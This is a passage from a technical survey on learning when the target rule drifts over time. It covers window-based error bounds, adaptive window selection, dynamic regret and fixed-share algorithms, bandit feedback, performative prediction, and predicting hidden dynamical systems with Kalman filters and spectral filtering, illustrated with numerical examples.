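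The theorems so far mostly bound the chance of a mistake averaged over all the data the learner might have seen. A listener may prefer a bound on the error of the particular rule they have learned, and Vertovec and colleagues (2025) provide one in the PAC style. Let μ be the average disagreement between the rules in the window and the rule that comes next, or an upper limit on that average. If the window is long enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned rule has an error of at most 4μ + ε. One factor of two allows for an unlucky window with twice the expected number of outdated labels, and the other comes from comparing two rules through those labels, as in step 3 above. For steady drift, μ is about mΔ/2, so the floor 4μ is about 2mΔ.

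Vertovec and colleagues also found a gap in Helmbold and Long's 1994 proof, which used an upper limit on the drift where the inequality required a lower one. They repaired it by assuming that the target moves by at least some minimum amount, but they need more examples as this minimum shrinks, which is odd because a slower target should be easier to follow. The proof works without the minimum if one compares the number of outdated labels with twice the largest value its expectation can take, instead of twice the expectation itself.

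For a single threshold, a total error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound by Vertovec and colleagues requires about 6,500 examples and a drift rate of at most about 0.000005. Helmbold and Long's lower bound rules out an error of 0.1 only when the drift rate is above about 0.55. The simple estimate ε²/d gives 0.01, which lies between these rates. Because constants matter so much here, the theory is much better at showing how the tolerable drift changes with ε and d than how large it is for a particular sender.

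### Choosing the window without knowing the drift rate

The best window length depends on the drift rate Δ, which the learner usually doesn't know. When some rule in the class is always exactly right, the learner can use the examples to help choose the length. A window of m examples contains about m²Δ/2 outdated labels that contradict the current rule. At the best length, m = √(d/Δ), this is about d/2, whatever the drift rate.

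Hanneke and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. The learner extends its window into the past for as long as some rule in the class makes no more than about d mistakes, plus an allowance for logarithmic and confidence terms. It applies the same test to every shorter window ending today, so that a long quiet past doesn't mask a recent change. After a sudden change, old and new examples increasingly contradict each other, so the window shrinks. The error is at most a constant times the best value that the window analysis gives for any window length, again up to a logarithmic factor. This holds even if the drift rate varies, with quiet periods and occasional complete changes of rule.

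The method fails when the labels are noisy. A sender who misspeaks one day in ten produces about ten contradictions every 100 days even without drift, so the listener would keep cutting the window unnecessarily. Hanneke and Liu Yang listed the general case as an open problem in 2019, and Mazzetto and Upfal solved it in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023).

Their learner starts with a window containing only the latest example. When the window holds r examples, the learner compares each rule's error rate on the last r examples with its error rate on the last 2r, and finds the largest difference across all rules in the class. If that difference is small enough to be due to chance, the learner doubles the window and repeats the test. Otherwise it stops and trains on the last r examples.

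If the difference is small, doubling the window is safe because the extra examples reduce the sampling error by more than the error they can add by being out of date. If the difference is large, stopping is safe because the distribution must have changed substantially somewhere in the last 2r examples, and any longer window would include that change. The learner only has to decide whether doubling the window would help. It never has to estimate the drift rate, which would often be impossible because it sees only one example from each day's distribution.

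The final error is within a constant factor of what the best window guarantees, plus a very small term for having tested several windows. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that no algorithm can do better in general by more than a constant factor. If the rule does not drift, the window keeps growing and the error goes to zero, even though the learner is not told that the rule is fixed.

A learner who adapts the window to the data can also do better than one who chooses it from the true drift rate. In an example by Mazzetto and Upfal, the sender switches the labels in two tiny strips of the scale back and forth every day. Successive rules differ by Δ, but no past rule is further than Δ from today's. A learner who plans for steady drift in one direction discards almost all the data and can guarantee only an error of order Δ^(1/3), or 0.1 if Δ is 0.001. The adaptive learner keeps the old data, and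 its error approaches order Δ.

*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) extended the idea to estimating how often each of many possible outcomes occurs, such as how often a sender uses each word. Earlier adaptive methods needed a fixed list of outcomes whose length the learner knew in advance. Mazzetto's method calculates the sampling error from the data, so the vocabulary can change over time or be infinite.

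All these guarantees concern the error on a given day. The next section covers dynamic regret, which compares the learner's total loss over time with that of a changing sequence of rules.

### When the change follows a pattern

The ε²/d limit assumes that the rule may move in any direction at any time. A learner that knows more about how the rule moves can often do better. *Learning Changing Concepts by Exploiting the Structure of Change* (Peter Bartlett, Shai Ben-David and Sanjeev Kulkarni, 2000) gives separate bounds for rules that change rarely and for other restricted kinds of drift.

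Rare changes cause fewer mistakes than steady ones. Suppose the threshold stays fixed for 1,000 days at a time and then jumps to any point on the scale. Once the listener has noticed a jump and discarded the older examples, the error after m days is about 1/m. Over 1,000 days, that adds up to between seven and eight mistakes, plus a few more for noticing the jump. If the threshold instead covers the same distance by moving 0.001 a day, the formula √(dΔ) gives an error of about 3% a day, or roughly 30 mistakes in 1,000 days. Steady movement causes more mistakes because it makes every example a little less accurate each day, whereas examples collected after a jump remain valid until the next jump.

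Drift in a constant direction helps even more. Yoav Freund and Yishay Mansour studied this case, which they called persistent drift, in 1997. Suppose the listener knows that the threshold moves by the same amount every day but doesn't know the amount or the starting point. If we plot temperature against date, the threshold traces a straight line, with the "warm" readings above it and the others below. The listener then has to learn a fixed half-space in two variables, a class with VC dimension 3. The entire history is usable, and the error falls roughly as 3/n after n days. After 3,000 days it is about 0.001, compared with a floor of about 0.02 for a listener who assumes only that Δ is at most 0.0001.

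This advantage lasts only while the sender's threshold keeps to the line. If the threshold slows down or turns back, old examples mislead the listener again, and the listener has to return to using a window of recent examples. A listener who knows how the threshold moves, except for some random disturbance, can use a method such as the Kalman filter, which a later section describes.

### What efficient algorithms can reach

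The window analysis assumes that the learner can find the rule with the fewest disagreements. This is easy for thresholds, since the listener only has to try one cutoff between each pair of neighbouring temperatures. For half-spaces with many measurements, it can take exponential time. Standard methods quickly find a half-space that fits all the examples if one exists. But drift puts outdated labels in the window, so usually none does, even when the sender has followed an exact rule every day.

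Helmbold and Long avoided this problem by drawing random subsamples from the window. A subsample may contain none of the troublesome labels, in which case a fast method can fit it perfectly. The learner repeats this many times and keeps the rule that does best on the whole window. But this approach tolerates only a lower drift rate, of order ε²/(d² ln(1/ε)), which corresponds to an error of about d√Δ instead of √(dΔ). With d = 100 and Δ = 0.000001, the error is about 0.1 instead of 0.01.

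Hanneke and colleagues closed this gap in one special case. For half-spaces whose boundary passes through the centre of a sphere, with inputs spread evenly over its surface, they gave a fast algorithm with an error of about √(dΔ). The algorithm can also choose which labels to request. It needs them for only a fraction of about √(dΔ) of the inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, because labels for inputs far from the current boundary add little information. This would suit a listener who can always see the thermometer but can ask to hear the word only occasionally.

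Without such a strong assumption about the inputs, noise makes the problem harder to compute even where it hardly affects how much can be learned from the data. Ma and colleagues assume only that every input is at least some margin γ from the boundary. Their fast algorithm updates a candidate rule after each example in a window of about Δ^(−2/3) examples, then picks the candidate that did best on a separate set of recent examples. If the sender is equally likely to mislabel any input, the algorithm's error exceeds the unavoidable noise by about Δ^(1/3)/γ. Unlimited computation would reduce this excess to about √Δ/γ. If the noise varies between inputs, the fast algorithm guarantees only that the total error is close to the highest noise rate.

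They also give evidence that no fast algorithm can do much better. In their hard case, the sender gives everything the same label, with a third of the labels wrong at random, and then the rule starts to drift in an unknown direction. The recent examples contain enough information to detect the drift, but no test that computes a low-degree polynomial of the data can detect it. Such tests cover many known fast methods, and a widely used conjecture holds that when they fail on a problem like this one, every fast algorithm does. If the conjecture is right, a learner with limited computing power and a noisy sender can tolerate a drift rate of only order ε³, instead of ε², for a fixed margin, which is a hundred times slower at ε = 0.01.

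## Keeping up when the rate of change is unknown or only a verdict comes back

A listener who has to act every day may care more about the total loss than about the error on any one day, and the sender's rule may change in bursts instead of by a steady amount. Dynamic regret, which suits this case, is the learner's total loss over T rounds minus that of a comparison sequence whose rule may change over time. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) uses the most demanding comparison, the best rule in every round.

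The older measure, static regret, compares the learner with the single best fixed rule, which can be a very weak standard. Suppose the sender swaps the words "warm" and "not warm" halfway through 10,000 days of similar weather. Every fixed rule is then wrong about half the time. A listener who is also wrong half the time has almost no static regret, but a dynamic regret of about 5,000.

The smallest achievable dynamic regret depends on the variation budget V. Each round's variation is the largest change in any rule's expected loss since the previous round, and V is an upper limit on the sum of these variations over all T rounds. If the weather follows a fixed distribution and the threshold has drift rate Δ, no rule's error rate changes by more than Δ a day, so V is at most ΔT. The same V can also describe long periods of little change with a few large jumps.

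### Restarting on a schedule

Besbes and colleagues take a learner designed for static regret and restart it every B rounds. This has two costs:

1. **Relearning.** Standard methods have a static regret of about √B over B rounds. There are T/B blocks, so relearning costs about T/√B in total.
2. **Staleness.** Suppose the losses change by v in total during a block. The rule that was best at the start gets worse by at most v, and the best achievable loss falls by at most v. Keeping the old rule therefore costs at most 2v per round, or 2vB per block. Over all blocks this adds up to at most 2BV.

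If we ignore constants, the regret is about T/√B + BV. For T = 10,000 and V = 10, three block lengths compare as follows.

| Block length B | Relearning, T/√B | Staleness, BV | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,000 | 250 | 2,250 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 400 | 500 | 4,000 | 4,500 |

The two terms are equal at B = (T/V)^(2/3), where each is T^(2/3)·V^(1/3). Under steady drift, V = ΔT, so the average regret per day is about Δ^(1/3). The agnostic window error also scales as Δ^(1/3).

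Besbes and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this order for convex losses when the learner sees only noisy slopes of the loss. In their hard case, each block uses one of two almost flat loss functions, chosen at random. These are so similar that the learner can't reliably tell them apart before the block ends. If the loss curves upward strongly around its minimum, as squared error does, the regret falls to about √(VT), or 320 in the example.

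Much as with total drift in the previous section, a learner can be sure that its average regret will fall to zero only if V grows more slowly than T. The target can still wander forever. For example, if it moves by 1/√t on day t, V grows only like √T. The average regret then falls as T^(−1/6), so the run has to become 64 times as long to halve it.

Restarting also throws away old experience that might still be useful. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, compared learners that train on all tasks so far with learners that reset at every task change. Old data gave a head start on a new task but could pull the learner towards outdated answers. The head start matters less the longer a task lasts, so beyond a critical duration, keeping conflicting old data does more harm than good. Under controlled drift, a learner that kept a window of recent tasks did better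 than either.

The best block length depends on V, which the learner may not know. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, solved this problem for a learner that sees only the reward of the action it took. Their method randomly schedules copies of a base learner to run for different durations, and always follows the active copy with the shortest scheduled run. Short runs can reveal large changes quickly, while long runs can reveal small ones. The method restarts when the results are no longer consistent with an unchanging environment.

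Its regret is about the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T, where L is the number of stretches without change. If the total change of 10 comes as ten jumps of size 1, then L is 11 and √(LT) is about 330. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives a similar guarantee in terms of V for convex losses, again without requiring V in advance.

### Fixed share

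A listener who hears the correct word can score every candidate rule each day, including the ones they didn't use. The fixed-share algorithm, from Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, takes advantage of this. In the form given by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, it works as follows:

1. Give each of the N candidate rules a weight of 1/N.
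2. Each day, pick a rule at random, with probability equal to its weight, and use its prediction.
3. After hearing the correct word, multiply the weight of every rule that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a learning rate such as 0.5. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take a small fraction α of the total weight and divide it equally among all N rules. A rule with weight v now has weight (1 − α)v + α/N.

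Step 4 lets the listener recover faster after a change. Suppose the sender has followed rule A for a long time, including 100 days on which A was right and rule B was wrong. Without step 4, B's weight is now e^(−50) times A's. If the sender switches to B, the listener needs another 100 days on which B is right and A is wrong before the two weights are equal. With step 4, α = 0.01 and ten rules, B's weight never falls below 0.001, so about 14 such days are enough. Step 4 also slightly raises the error while the sender's rule stays the same, because some weight always stays on poor rules.

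With 1,024 candidate rules and ten changes over 10,000 days, the bound by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues allows on average at most about 900 more mistakes than the best sequence of eleven rules. With a million candidate rules, it allows about 1,100. The bound grows slowly with the number of rules because it depends on the logarithm of the number of possible sequences. The algorithm keeps only one weight per rule.

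These figures are for the best values of α and η, which depend on the number of changes. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) cites AdaNormalHedge, an alternative by Haipeng Luo and Robert Schapire that has no such parameters to set.

### When an adversary picks the weather

The fixed-share bound is useful when the rule changes rarely. If the threshold moves a little every day, the exact sequence of rules has thousands of changes and the bound guarantees nothing. Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization With Concept Drift* (2010), studied daily movement under an adversary who chooses each day's input distribution and rule after seeing everything so far.

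Such an adversary needs some restriction. Otherwise it could place every temperature right beside the threshold and toss a coin to decide which way the threshold moves, and every listener would be wrong half the time. Crammer and colleagues therefore call certain pairs of rules near, and require near rules to disagree on at most a share λ of each day's inputs. Within that limit, the temperatures can change completely from one day to the next. The sender moves to a near rule every day, apart from a few larger shifts.

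For N candidate rules, restarting gives an average error of about √(λ ln N) if the sender always follows some rule in the class. Without that assumption, the average regret is about (λ ln N)^(1/3). Both bounds have the same form as the window bounds, with λ in place of Δ and ln N in place of d.

For a threshold, Crammer and colleagues give a simpler method. The listener keeps an interval of thresholds that are still possible and predicts the word that most of the interval supports. The correct word then rules out part of the interval, and the listener extends what remains at both ends by the most the threshold can move in a day. If the correct word rules out the whole interval, the threshold has made a larger shift, and the listener starts again from the full scale. If larger shifts are rare, the long-run error is at most √(5λ), or about 2.2% for λ = 0.0001. No method can do better than order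 √λ. Changing weather therefore adds little to this listener's error, as long as the weather can't concentrate around the threshold.

### The price of a verdict

Now suppose the listener hears only whether each reply was right, and one of N candidate rules is exactly right and never changes. If there are two possible replies, the listener can give the one that most of the remaining rules produce. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so the listener makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 10 for N = 1,024.

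With M possible replies, the listener gives the most popular one, which at least 1/M of the surviving rules recommend. A verdict of "wrong" eliminates those rules and perhaps no others. After m mistakes, at most N(1 − 1/M)^m rules survive, which is no more than N·e^(−m/M). The right rule always survives, so this number can't fall below 1, and m is therefore at most M ln N. For N = 1,024 and M = 100, the limit is about 690 mistakes. A listener who heard the correct reply after each mistake would make at most 10, because at most half of the surviving rules can have recommended a correct reply that wasn't the most popular, and only those rules would remain.

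Learning from verdicts alone can lead to more mistakes whatever method the listener uses, not only voting. Suppose a sender uses two signals, and each calls for one of 100 replies. A listener who hears the correct reply after each attempt makes at most two mistakes, one for each signal. A listener told only whether each reply was right has to try the replies one by one and may make 198 mistakes, 99 for each signal.

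Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, proved that for any class of rules, receiving only verdicts multiplies the number of mistakes by at most 8M log M when some rule is exactly right. The bound by Filmus and colleagues mentioned earlier is of order M, without the logarithm. When no rule is exactly right, Daniely and Halbertal's factor is about √M, ignoring logarithms.

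If the rule changes, the listener may have to make these mistakes again. Suppose the sender switches to another of the 1,024 rules every 1,000 days and announces each switch. The voting argument then guarantees an error rate of at most 1% if the listener sees the correct replies, and at most 69% if it sees only verdicts.

Juba and Vempala (2011), in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals Is Equivalent to On-Line Learning*, proved that for some simple goals, achieving the goal by communicating with an unfamiliar partner is equivalent to learning with a bounded number of mistakes. This requires the user to be able to sense progress, a condition explained in a later section.

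### Why the learner has to keep exploring

If exactly one reply is right in each situation, a change that matters will cause the learner's reply to be marked wrong. But often several replies work to different degrees, and then a better one can appear without changing the verdict on the learner's current reply.

Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, analysed a case like this. A listener can respond to a signal in five ways. The usual response always scores 0.5. The other four score 0.25, but at some unknown time one of them may rise to 0.75. A listener who only gives the usual response will keep scoring 0.5 and never find out about the change.

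Suppose the listener tries a random alternative with probability p each round. Before a change, it loses 0.25 on each try. After a change, it needs 4/p rounds on average to find the improved response, and it loses 0.25 in each of those rounds. Assuming the change comes early, the losses over 10,000 rounds are as follows.

| Probability of exploring, p | Cost if nothing changes | Average wait after a change | Cost of waiting |
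|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 20 rounds | 5 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 200 rounds | 50 |
| 0.002 | 5 | 2,000 rounds | 500 |
| 0 | 0 | never finds it | up to 2,500 |

Zhang proved that no method can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor.

The scores in the example contain no noise, so observing a response's score once reveals its current value. The regret comes entirely from having to check responses individually. With A = 5 responses, V = 10 and T = 10,000, the best achievable regret without noise is of order √(AVT) by Zhang's theorem, or about 700. If the listener could see all five scores after each round, choosing the previous round's best response would add regret of at most twice the latest change each round, or about 20 in total.

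Knowing V can make further exploration unnecessary. If V is 0.1, no score can move by more than 0.1, so after trying each response once, the listener can permanently discard any that scored more than 0.2 below the best. In the example, that removes all four alternatives. A listener who doesn't know V can't safely do this. Zhang proved that, even without noise, no single method can match, for every V, the best method that knows V. In the worst case, the ratio of its regret to that of the best method grows at least as fast as (T/A)^(1/4).

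This is compatible with Wei and Luo's result, because their guarantee allows regret of about √T even when nothing changes, so the learner can still explore. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) notes that methods that don't need the amount of change as an input may sacrifice static regret. Its algorithm achieves the optimal rates for both kinds of regret, but it must be given the number of changes and works only for losses without noise.

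### When the learner causes the change

So far the mapping has mostly changed independently of the learner, but the learner can also cause the change. A recommendation system changes the tastes it predicts, and a sender may adjust their words to suit a listener. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named such cases performative prediction in 2020.

The loop settles when the listener's guess equals the threshold it produces. For example, suppose each day's threshold is 0.3 plus half of the listener's latest guess, and the listener then adopts that threshold as the next guess. From a guess of 0.5, the threshold goes to 0.55, then 0.575, and so on towards 0.6. A guess of 0.6 produces a threshold of 0.6, so neither changes any more.

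More generally, suppose raising the guess by one unit moves the threshold by b units. Each update then multiplies the distance from the resting point by b, so the loop settles if b is between −1 and 1. If b is −1, as when the threshold is always 1.1 minus the guess, the guesses alternate between 0.5 and 0.6 forever. If b is below −1, the swings widen until they reach the ends of the scale. If b is above 1, the guess and the threshold both keep moving in the same direction.

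Smaller updates can reduce the swings. A listener who moves only halfway to each new threshold reaches the resting point of 0.55 in one step when b is −1. But no step size helps when b is above 1, because the sender then moves further than the listener in the same direction. Even when the listener can reach the resting point, outside changes can keep moving it, so the listener still has to track it.

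Regret is a less natural measure of success here because it usually compares the learner with the rules that would have done best on the days that actually occurred, and different guesses would have led to different days. A listener could have low regret and still have pushed the sender towards a rule that is harder to learn.

The number of mistakes can stay bounded if people respond to the learner's rule in a known way. *Online Learning with Improving Agents* (2026) studies people who change their features, within fixed limits, in response to the current rule. The learner observes only whether it was wrong. If some rule in the class is always right, the best mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee equals a version of the Littlestone dimension that accounts for these responses.

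*Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, December 2025) bounds the gap between a learner's average measured loss and the average loss its rules would have had one step later, after the data had moved. The bound doesn't require the loop to settle. Each step's drift combines the movement that would have happened if the learner had done nothing with the extra movement its action caused. If C is the total of both over T steps, the gap is at most of order 1/√T + C/T, under smoothness assumptions and with limited learner actions. Zaichyk also proves that the gap can be this large.

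With 10,000 steps, the first term is about 0.01. If the data distribution moves by 0.05 per step on average, the second term is about 0.05. More steps won't reduce the second term, but a learner that reacts less to passing fluctuations might.

The bound concerns how well past scores predict the next one, so a small gap doesn't mean the learner makes few mistakes. The learner also can't always work out the gap from its own scores. In Zaichyk's hard case, the data distribution repeatedly moves a small distance δ in one of two directions and then returns. The direction changes the next loss by an amount proportional to δ, but the evidence about which way the distribution moved is proportional only to δ². If δ is small enough, the learner can't reliably identify the directions, even after many moves.

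## Predicting a hidden system from its past outputs

In the last three sections the listener could see the temperature every day. Now suppose the listener has only the sender's reports. A single report says little about the situation behind it, but a sequence can reveal more if that situation changes in a regular way. The standard model has a hidden state x, a rule f that moves the state forward one step, and a rule h that turns the state into an output:

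x_{t+1} = f(x_t), y_t = h(x_t).

The rule f is called the dynamics. The listener sees the outputs up to today and tries to predict tomorrow's. For now, both rules stay fixed.

### When outputs reveal the state

A system is observable if a long enough stretch of its outputs determines its hidden state. Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea for linear systems, where each part of the next state and each output is a weighted sum of the parts of the current state.

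Suppose a greenhouse warms by the same amount every day. Its state has two parts, the temperature and the daily rise. If the sender reports a temperature of 20.0 on the first day and 20.5 on the second, the listener can subtract to find a rise of 0.5. The listener then knows the whole state and can predict that the third report will be 21.0.

Now suppose the sender reports only the daily rise, which is always 0.5 degrees. The listener can predict every report perfectly but can never work out whether the greenhouse is at 5 degrees or 35, because the temperature has no effect on the rise.

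If a linear system follows x_{t+1} = Ax_t and y_t = Cx_t, its outputs from the first day on are Cx₁, CAx₁, CA²x₁ and so on. With d hidden numbers, we can test whether the system is observable by stacking the rows C, CA, …, CA^{d−1} into a matrix. The system is observable if this matrix has rank d (*Logarithmic Regret Bound in Partially Observable Linear Dynamical Systems*, 2020), because only one starting state then fits the outputs. When the sender reports the temperature, the rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent, so the rank is 2. When the sender reports the rise, both rows are (0, 1), so the rank is 1.

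### Tracking the state when the dynamics are known

A listener who knows A and C can track the state with an observer, a method David Luenberger developed. The observer keeps an estimate of the state, updates it using the known dynamics, and corrects it in proportion to the error in the predicted output. The gain, L, sets how much of the error is added to each part of the estimate. In the greenhouse example, suppose the listener starts with estimates of zero for both the temperature and its rise, then corrects the temperature by twice the error and the rise by the error itself.

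| Day | True temperature and rise | Estimated temperature and rise | Report minus predicted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 20.5, 0.5 | 40.0, 20.0 | −19.5 |
| 3 | 21.0, 0.5 | 21.0, 0.5 | 0 |

The estimate is exact by the third day. In general, each step multiplies the estimation error by the matrix A − LC. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the factors by which the separate components of the error shrink or grow. If the system is observable, the listener can choose L to make the error shrink to zero as fast as they like.

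A large gain makes the estimate more sensitive to noise in the reports. With the gain above, a report that is one degree too high raises the temperature estimate by two degrees. The Kalman filter is an observer whose gain balances this sensitivity against the need to keep up with the system. Its estimates are optimal if the dynamics are known and the noise follows a bell curve.

For example, suppose the temperature wanders by a random amount each day, with mean zero and variance q = 0.01, and each report adds noise of variance r = 1. We can find the filter's long-run error in three steps:

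1. Let P be the variance of the listener's error after hearing today's report. The temperature then takes another random step, so the variance rises to P + q.
2. The next report is a second estimate of the temperature, with variance r. The best weighted average of the two estimates has variance (P + q)r/(P + q + r).
3. In the long run this must equal P again. Multiplying out gives P² + qP − qr = 0, so P = (−q + √(q² + 4qr))/2.

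With these numbers, P is about 0.095. When q is much smaller than r, P is close to √(qr), which is 0.1 here. The error variance is 1 after the first report, 0.50 after the second, 0.21 after the fifth and 0.13 after the tenth, and it never falls below 0.095. If the temperature were fixed, the variance would be 1/t after t reports and would approach zero.

This is another error floor, with the same cause as the one for drifting thresholds. If the listener simply averaged the last 17 reports, the error variance would be about 0.11, so even the optimal method, with full knowledge of how the temperature moves, does only slightly better than a well-chosen window. To halve the error variance, q has to fall to about a quarter of its current value.

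A good filter must also recover from a bad starting guess. In linear systems, this ability is closely related to observability. *Observability and nonlinear filtering* (2007) extends the connection to many nonlinear systems.

### Predicting without finding the dynamics

A listener who doesn't know A and C could try to estimate them first. This is difficult because the outputs depend on high powers of A, so the error has many local minima where a fitting method can get stuck. Even a good estimate may not give a good observer, since for some systems small errors in A and C lead to a very different gain.

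An observer's prediction is a weighted sum of past outputs. In the wandering-temperature example, the Kalman filter gives the latest report a weight of 0.095, the one before it 0.086, the one before that 0.078 and so on, each about 0.905 times the last. A listener who only needs to predict could learn these weights directly by regression. But if the factor were 0.999, thousands of past outputs would matter, and the listener would need a lot of data to learn a separate weight for each.

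Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Learning Linear Dynamical Systems via Spectral Filtering*, found a way to shorten the list. The sequences 1, α, α², … for all α between 0 and 1 are very similar, so a combination of a few fixed sequences, called filters, can closely approximate any of them. The best filters are the leading eigenvectors of a fixed matrix whose entry in row i and column j is 2/((i + j)³ − (i + j)). Its eigenvalues fall exponentially, and for sequences of length 1,000 the 27th is about 10⁻¹⁶. A learner therefore needs only a few dozen weights and can find the best ones by ordinary least squares, which has no false minima.

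Their method filters a system's known inputs and works for linear systems whose matrix A is symmetric, which rules out oscillation. Over T steps, its average squared error exceeds that of the best such system by about 1/√T, ignoring logarithms. The number of filters doesn't depend on the number of hidden variables. An older family of methods, described in *Supervised Learning for Dynamical System Learning* (2015), often avoids estimating the hidden state too, but it works from the averages and correlations of the outputs.

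### Observation Spectral Filtering

Observation Spectral Filtering (OSF), from Dogariu, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics*, applies the filters to the outputs themselves. This lets it predict systems whose inputs are hidden or absent, including nonlinear ones. It works as follows:

1. Compute the fixed filters before seeing any data.
2. At each step, collect the last few outputs, and apply each filter to the whole history of outputs.
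3. Predict the next output as a weighted sum of these numbers.
4. When the true output arrives, update the weights by online least squares.

The theorem for nonlinear systems assumes that the states and outputs stay within some distance R of zero, and that both rules are nonexpansive. A nonexpansive f never moves two states further apart, and a nonexpansive h never makes two outputs differ by more than their states do. Chaotic systems, where small differences grow, break the second assumption. So does the sender who says "warm" above an exact threshold, since temperatures of 0.499 and 0.501 are almost the same state but can produce opposite words. If the thermometer has only finitely many readings, counting any two different states as equally far apart avoids this problem.

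The proof replaces the nonlinear system with a huge linear one. It divides the possible states into small cells of size ε and represents the current state as a list with a 1 for the cell it occupies and 0s elsewhere. The dynamics become a table of which cell leads to which, and applying this table is a linear operation. Rounding to the nearest cell adds an error of at most ε per step, and because f never magnifies errors, they add up to only about tε after t steps.

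With three hidden variables and R = 1, keeping this error below 0.01 for 100 steps could take 8 trillion cells. A system this large appears only in the proof, as the standard that the algorithm's predictions must match, so nobody has to build it.

How hard this linear system is to observe depends on how the observer's error changes over time. OSF can closely match an observer if each component of the observer's error stays constant, fades without oscillating, or fades quickly. The difficult components are oscillations that fade slowly or never. A suitable gain can remove these, but it may make the errors grow before they shrink. In the greenhouse table, for example, the error in the estimated rise went from 0.5 to 19.5 before it vanished.

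The constant Q* measures how much the errors can grow before they decay. If we write A − LC as HDH⁻¹, where D is diagonal, the product ‖H‖·‖H⁻¹‖ bounds this growth. Q* is the smallest value of this product over all gains L that leave only the manageable components. For a nonlinear system, Dogariu and colleagues take the limit of Q* as the cells shrink.

For a single output per step, the total squared error over T steps is at most of order

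R²·log³(RQ*T/γ)/γ + R²·log(Q*)/ρ.

Here γ is the smallest share by which the quickly fading components shrink each step, and ρ is the corresponding share for the slowly fading ones. The total grows only as the cube of a logarithm, so the average error goes to zero. If T dominates the logarithm, going from a thousand steps to a million raises the bound on the total about eightfold and divides the bound on the average by about 125.

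The bound also depends on Q* only through its logarithm, which matters because Q* can be enormous. If the N difficult components have well-separated eigenvalues and show up clearly in the outputs, log Q* is at most about N, and the total error is at most about R²N³, ignoring logarithms. For a listener who always repeats the last output, the same kind of argument gives an error bound of R²Q*/ρ, which can be exponential in N.

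Some systems have a small Q* because of their physics. If every transition at equilibrium is as common as its reverse, the linear version of the system has no oscillating components. One example is a particle jostled by heat in a fixed energy landscape.

In *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Ran-Milo, Assos and Hazan (2026) count the difficult components more directly for linear systems with known inputs. If k components oscillate persistently, grow, or can't be separated from one another, their learner needs about k weights, and its average squared error over T steps is at most about k²/T, ignoring logarithms. They also prove that no fixed set of fewer than k filters can work for all such systems if the weights are bounded. Their analysis allows components that grow, as long as the inputs keep the outputs bounded.

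### Tests on simulated systems

Dogariu and colleagues tested OSF on three nonlinear systems: the Lorenz system, a double pendulum on a moving cart, and a set of 64 coupled particle coordinates with random jostling. The Lorenz system consists of three equations that Edward Lorenz devised in 1963 as a simple model of the atmosphere. OSF used 24 filters and the latest output, and the researchers averaged the results over 12 random seeds.

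The Lorenz system is chaotic, so the theorem doesn't cover it. OSF still learned to predict it, both from all three variables and from a single random combination of them, where it had 25 weights to learn. A linear observer with 64 hidden variables, fitted directly by gradient descent, had 4,288 parameters and was unstable. Extended dynamic mode decomposition (eDMD), a standard method that fits linear dynamics to a set of nonlinear functions of the current output, worked with all three variables but did poorly with the single combination. Applying OSF's filters to the same nonlinear functions gave the best predictions when all three variables were observed.

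The results on the pendulum were similar. On the jostled particles, OSF's error fell to about the size of the random steps, which no method can predict.

The researchers also estimated ρ for each system. The theorem suggests that prediction errors should become small after about 1/ρ steps.

| System | Hidden variables | Estimated ρ | 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 3 | 0.00168 | about 600 steps |
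| Double pendulum | 8 | 0.00477 | about 210 steps |
| Jostled particles | 64 | 0.000694 | about 1,440 steps |

In practice, OSF often started to improve at once, so the bound's dependence on ρ is probably too pessimistic.

Ran-Milo and colleagues compared four predictors on a simulated linear system to separate the effects of the ingredients. The system had 503 hidden variables but only three difficult components: one that grew by 30% a step and a pair that produced a slowly fading oscillation. Each predictor learned 16 weights over 200,000 steps. The table gives their squared error over the last 10,000 steps, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1.

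| Predictor | Best of five runs | Worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recent inputs only | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Filtered inputs only | 0.0052 | 0.061 |
| Recent inputs and outputs | 0.000017 | 0.000091 |
| All three kinds | 0.000000008 | 0.000000017 |

The two predictors that used past outputs did far better than the two that used only inputs. A few recent outputs let the learner cancel the growing component and the oscillation. The filters account for the hundreds of components that only fade.

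Filters need the whole history at every step. *Spectral Distillation* (Galanti, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by converting a trained OSF predictor into an ordinary linear system that carries forward a short summary. In a test with 64 slowly fading hidden variables, the conversion changed the predictions by at most 1.5%. When the true system didn't oscillate, the converted predictor's squared error was 0.000023, compared with 0.0006 for a general linear system of the same size trained directly. When it did, the errors were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0015, but direct training took about 75 times as long.

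### Systems that resist prediction

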